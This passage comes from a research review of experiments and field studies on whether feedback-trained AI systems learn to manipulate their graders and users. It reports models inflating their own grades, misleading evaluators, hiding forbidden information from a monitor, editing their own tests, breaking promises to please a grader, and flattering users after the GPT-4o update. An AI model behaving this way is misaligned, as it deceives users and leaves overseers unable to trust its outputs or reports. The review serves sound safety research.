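Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique. They pointed out that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate judges with no time to read it. That is a reasonable experiment on poorly informed feedback, but it differs from the ordinary practice that readers of the original paper had in mind, and the paper hadn't mentioned the choice.

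The critics didn't repeat the measurements on people, so the critique does not overturn the finding that evaluators who could read the full story accepted more wrong answers after training. It does undermine the claim that normal training would have this effect. The critique casts less doubt on the programming result. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Neither task required planning. The models produced one answer at a time, and training reinforced the kinds of answer that scored well.

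### A model that grades itself

In Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment, a model's own grade served as its reward, with no person involved in the grading. The model learned to inflate its grade with little training, which took 500 rounds and reused the same 100 examples.

It is the closest match among these experiments to seizing the reward button, so it is a useful comparison for the two studies of human judges.

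| | What the model corrupted | How readily it appeared | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa and Ting | Its own grade | Within 500 rounds, most strongly on summaries | Taking the reward from an outside score, which left only ordinary overconfidence |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | Within a few rounds, in all four settings | Nothing completely; judges removed some of it and encouraged subtler forms |
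| Wen and colleagues | Real evaluators' judgement | In a set-up that mostly prevented correct answers | Full stories and a newer model, in a rerun without human evaluators |

Self-grading was simple to fix because the researchers could use the correct answers, or a standard formula for scoring summaries, and the model couldn't affect either. In the therapy setting, the obvious substitute for the user's rating is another judge's opinion, but the booking results show how a model can learn to evade such a judge. The two cases illustrate, in working systems, Demski's distinction between the easy and hard problems of wireheading.

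The simple fix may not work for agents that plan. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation could inflate its grades even when they have no effect on reward, because people read the grades when deciding whether to trust or deploy it. Their models showed no sign of doing this. If it happened, the model's answers would be affecting the world, which direct learning also has to assume does not happen.

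### Whether the model sides with its grader

None of these experiments can show whether a model is pursuing approval itself, because a habit of flattery and a deliberate pursuit of ratings produce the same replies as long as flattery earns ratings. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two by changing what the model believes its grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour changes.

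To give the model a belief about the grader's preferences, the researchers trained it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described those preferences as fact. The documents never showed a model acting on the preferences, so the model being trained had no behaviour to copy. The researchers didn't put the belief in the prompt because capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model chose the user's preference on the grounds that graders would reward it for doing so.

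A belief about the grader isn't enough by itself. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. The researchers therefore set the grader against a rival, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, and trained two copies of the model with the preferences reversed. For a coding style $f$,

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ if the grader wants } f - \text{rate of } f \text{ if the rival wants } f$$

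In each copy, the other party wants the opposite style. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader whichever style the grader wants.

They measured this in four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The styles were trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's lead over every rival grew from the early version to the late one. The gaps between pairs of rivals hardly changed, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to everyone. The trend was clear on some tests and weak on others.

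The researchers then gave the model a choice with more at stake. It had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and the job then turned out to require that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing and leaders want honesty | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty and leaders want the job finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
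| Late | **87%** | **9%** |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it read any documents. So the documents about honesty made it honest, against the supposed wishes of the company's leaders, while the documents about finishing the job left its rate of broken promises about the same. A test on falsifying official records gave a similar pattern.

The same method gave a larger gap for models that cheat. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to edit its own tests. The trained model's average grader gap on one style choice was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training raised the gap only from 2 to 15 points for another open model, Kimi K2.5.

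These results count against the strongest reading of Turner's 2022 argument. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking so that it excludes a model that merely repeats whatever earned reward. The model must represent its grader and act on that representation, which the late version of o3 did much more than the early one. Like Demski, they explain that reward-seeking is hard to remove because a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly earns full reward, so training does not penalise it. In an example from their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4.

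Turner's current prediction still stands, since following a grader's preference about quotation marks isn't tampering with the reward signal. The evidence for the upward trend comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. The researchers had to adjust the documents repeatedly before the method worked, so a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. They checked the method on models they had each trained to please one particular party. It identified the right party in nearly every case, but on three of four tests it didn't show the user-pleasing model favouring users over the grader.

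Evidence from newer models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

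Of these experiments, this one is the most directly relevant to agents that plan. In some transcripts, the late version of o3 recalls that the leaders demand honesty, considers whether the grader would pass an honest failure, decides that it wouldn't, and breaks its promise. The researchers chose those transcripts because they were striking, but the difference between 87% and 9% doesn't depend on them. The grader in the documents was an automatic program. If a person did the grading, a model with this tendency would have a reason to try to influence that person's judgement, but the study didn't test this.

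### Approval of single steps

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA so that a planning agent earns nothing by spending early steps on making its judge easier to satisfy. If $r^I$ is an action's immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of its later usefulness, the two kinds of training credit the action at step $i$ with these amounts:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

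Besides the block-moving grid, the researchers tested MONA on language models from the Gemini 1.5 Flash family, using two-step tasks. In one task, the model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for writing thorough ones. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote much better code.

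In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to approve it. The applicant's nationality helped predict the right answer, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its rewritten text and use it in the second step. With MONA, the model did not learn to do this, because MONA did not reward the first step for improving the decision in the second.

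The reward lost in the programming task came from cheating, so it was not a real loss. Farquhar and colleagues expect real losses when the overseer doesn't understand a good strategy. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol at Go, played a move that leading players first thought was a blunder. An overseer who agreed with them would have trained it not to play such moves.

MONA doesn't prevent single-step cheating, so it would have done little to prevent most of the behaviour in the simulated conversations. Lying about a booking and agreeing with an extremist both please the user immediately. But in the advice setting, the reward for talking someone into smoking arrives after the person has tried it. Under MONA, the first reply would get no credit for that later rating. An overseer would have to judge the advice itself, without seeing how the user felt afterwards.

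MONA also controls only what training rewards. If a model already has a goal from another source, such as a character its developers gave it, the model may still carry out a plan over many steps to influence people. MONA wouldn't reinforce that plan, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent it either.

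## Deployed chatbots and studies of persuasion

The simulated users in the training experiments approved of whatever the researchers had written them to approve of. We need data from real people to learn whether the signals they give reward an AI for influencing them, and whether an AI can change them enough to increase its reward.

Such data can support three claims. The first is that a system influences people. The second is that training strengthened this influence because it raised the system's score. The third and strongest is that the system influences people because it expects doing so to raise its score. Only the first is true of a rain forecast, which leads people to take umbrellas but was not trained to have that effect and does not plan for it.

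### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

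OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

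A small increase in the weight given to users' ratings can be enough to make a flattering reply score higher than a candid one. In an invented example, the candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' ratings, while the flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the two signals have equal weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.70 to 0.65. If the main signal's weight falls from 50% to 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.68.

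OpenAI's automated tests before the launch looked good, and so did its A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with other people's. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users approved of it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a poor check for sycophancy because they measured users' approval, which training had just begun to reward.

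Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for the *New York Times* in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to The Decoder's summary, a version labelled "HH" became the favourite in the A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. On this account, selection happened twice, first when ratings strengthened some replies during training and again when return visits helped managers choose which version to release. Return visits cover a longer period than a thumbs-up because they depend on what a user wants later, which the current conversation can affect.

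After the withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that behavioural problems could now block a release even when the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testers. For its next major model, GPT-5, the company graded replies for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward in training (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a fixed set of prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

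That is a large improvement, and the live figures suggest it isn't just an artifact of the test set. But OpenAI doesn't state whether the grader that measured the improvement differed from the one used in training. If the same grader did both, training wouldn't have penalized flattery too subtle for it to detect, and the measurement wouldn't have counted it. The booking model that Williams and colleagues trained similarly moved to forms of manipulation that its judge overlooked.

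Many users also protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring the old model back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes someone who credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. People may have missed its warmth rather than its flattery. Still, a company that removes a trait its users are attached to will face strong pressure to restore it.

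The episode is good evidence that feedback from real users can reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear. But OpenAI changed several things together and hasn't published a test of the new signal alone, so the signal's effect can't be separated from the effects of the other changes. The company also didn't measure whether the update changed anyone's beliefs or wants. Its account of what happened could be true even if the model wasn't seeking approval.

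### How users rate harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for another chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They called these effects "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next, and they counted the cases where it did separately.

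| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 1 in 300 |

These fractions are small, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The problem was also concentrated in certain subjects. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

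Claude rarely invented false beliefs outright. More often, a user who suspected a plot or a divine calling asked Claude for confirmation, Claude gave it emphatically, and the user built on the answer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a similar pattern. In its participants' logs, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. The study covers delusional conversations, so this figure can't be applied to ordinary use.

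Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Where there were signs of actual harm, people who had adopted a distorted belief still gave above-average ratings, while those who had acted or judged against their own values gave ratings well below average. Many in the second group expressed regret, for example by saying "it wasn't me" of a message Claude had drafted. Such feedback would discourage influence that people notice and regret, but encourage influence that leaves them convinced, of which Ruth's drug is an extreme case.

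Part of this contrast comes from the method, however. The researchers recognised harmful actions largely by the user's regret, and an unhappy user is likely to give a thumbs-down. They recognised distorted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which pleased users make. They also compared harmful conversations with all conversations, rather than with harmless influence alone. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply, and users who rate conversations may not be typical.

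High ratings affect training only if developers use them, and developers usually train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which reply people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out harmful answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce up to 32 replies to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share of harmful ones, so this preference model was roughly neutral, whereas users' raw ratings had tended to favour the harmful conversations. The study found influence on real people, but only weak evidence that Claude's training had rewarded it.

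### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied attempts to change people's minds, which is harder than confirming what they already suspect. The four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

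| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human message length and speed | About 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense and stood to win cash prizes. They were coached by practising against the AI and could look up what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. The coaching made no statistically clear difference to how persuasive they were.

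In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and one with an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When it was limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false.

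This is quite different from the toddler comparison, in which the helper steers someone by knowing exactly how to set up the question, because the AI didn't need to find a person's weak points. But an evaluator judging an AI's case for its own work would also face a large number of claims, and these participants were poor at telling which ones were false.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Any effect on donations was also undetectable about four and a half months after the conversation. In the model of Bob and the recommender, by contrast, one costly change earned a reward at every later step because it lasted. A change that mostly wears off within a year is worthwhile only if the system gets its reward quickly,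 as with a donation or a rating, or keeps repeating the persuasion.

The researchers told the AI to persuade people, so their experiments show that current systems can have considerable influence when instructed to. They didn't test whether ordinary training rewards systems for influencing people, or whether systems would choose to do so to achieve another goal.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

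People in those experiments had agreed to a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot service, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid registered voters from three American states to use it for everyday tasks.

After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

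| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Words in the sentences naming the policy, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The 1 percentage point estimate has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so on its own it is compatible with no effect. The shift on the broader attitude measure was barely statistically significant.

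Lack of opportunity explains part of the gap. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. If only the people who received an argument were affected, the effect on them was about 0.068 standard deviations, double the original estimate but still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

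The rest probably has several causes. A passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a hidden argument might have come weeks before the final survey, so its effect could have faded by then. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14. However, those people weren't a random group, and the estimate was lower when the researchers extended the window to a week.

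Velez and colleagues found no sign that the small effects of slow influence add up. They used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations over eight weeks, 2.4 times the average of 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. Because both averages are low, the result is weak evidence about someone who hears the same message every day.

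The hidden argument was still somewhat noticeable. People who used the chatbot with the hidden argument were slightly more likely than those who used the unmodified one to think it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less inclined to keep using it. That would be a poor trade-off for a company that depends on returning customers, although actual use didn't fall detectably during the study.

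These results are reassuring about one threat, in which a company secretly changes a chatbot's instructions to push a political position. They are less informative about the human manipulation problem, partly because the researchers' chatbot always had to argue against what the person believed. An agent that gains by making people easier to please can push them in whichever direction they resist least, and the ratings of Claude suggest that people welcome being told they were right.

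Basic income also seldom comes up in conversation, but every conversation gives a chatbot a chance to affect how much someone relies on it or how generously they rate it. The heating controller that lowered the temperature by a quarter of a degree a week had such a chance every night. Finally, the study's chatbot followed a fixed instruction and received no reward for success, so the study can't show what a system would do if training reinforced whatever worked.

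In a smaller test relevant to training, the researchers took 437 opening messages from the hidden group's conversations, generated new replies under the open-persuasion instruction, and scored both sets of replies with a reward model. The hidden-persuasion replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on approval might therefore make a persuasive chatbot argue more subtly. The test didn't include replies without persuasion, so it doesn't show that such training would favour hidden persuasion over none.

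### Feeds that change what people follow

Social media feeds offer a longer record, and their ranking programs choose posts largely by predicting what users will click, watch or share. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either a chronological feed or X's algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023.

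People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 0.14 standard deviations more engaged, and their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Partisanship and hostility between the parties didn't change measurably.

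Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one didn't reverse the effect. The algorithm had shown more posts by conservative activists, some users began to follow those accounts, and people keep seeing the accounts they follow after the algorithm is off. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps to explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching the algorithm off. Following an account also lets influence last without anyone repeating the argument. A single AI conversation, whose effects faded, had no similar way to keep influencing people. The comparison between the two switches is weakened, though, because only about a quarter of the participants started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that setting may respond differently from others.

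The experiment supports the arrow from posts to opinions in the causal diagram for a recommender, but it doesn't test the arrow from opinions to clicks. An incentive to change opinions requires both. X's algorithm may promote activists because their posts attract attention, and the change in opinion may be a side effect with no benefit to the platform. If users became more active *because* their views had changed, that would be evidence that the algorithm is rewarded for the change itself.

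In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) made social media feeds less divisive and measured how engagement changed. For six months around the 2024 US presidential election, a browser extension rearranged what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Five alternative rankings promoted conciliatory posts, posts that appealed to both parties, or reliable news.

Hostility between the parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The increase on X suggests that platforms do not always gain by making their users more hostile. The extension worked only on desktop computers and did not change the incentives of people who write posts,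 so a platform that changed its own ranking might see larger effects.

Neither experiment shows that a feed changes opinions as a means to more clicks. To test that, researchers would have to change what a system predicts about people's reactions and see whether its choices changed too, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3's beliefs about its grader. That requires access to the system, but the researchers in both feed experiments worked from outside the platforms.
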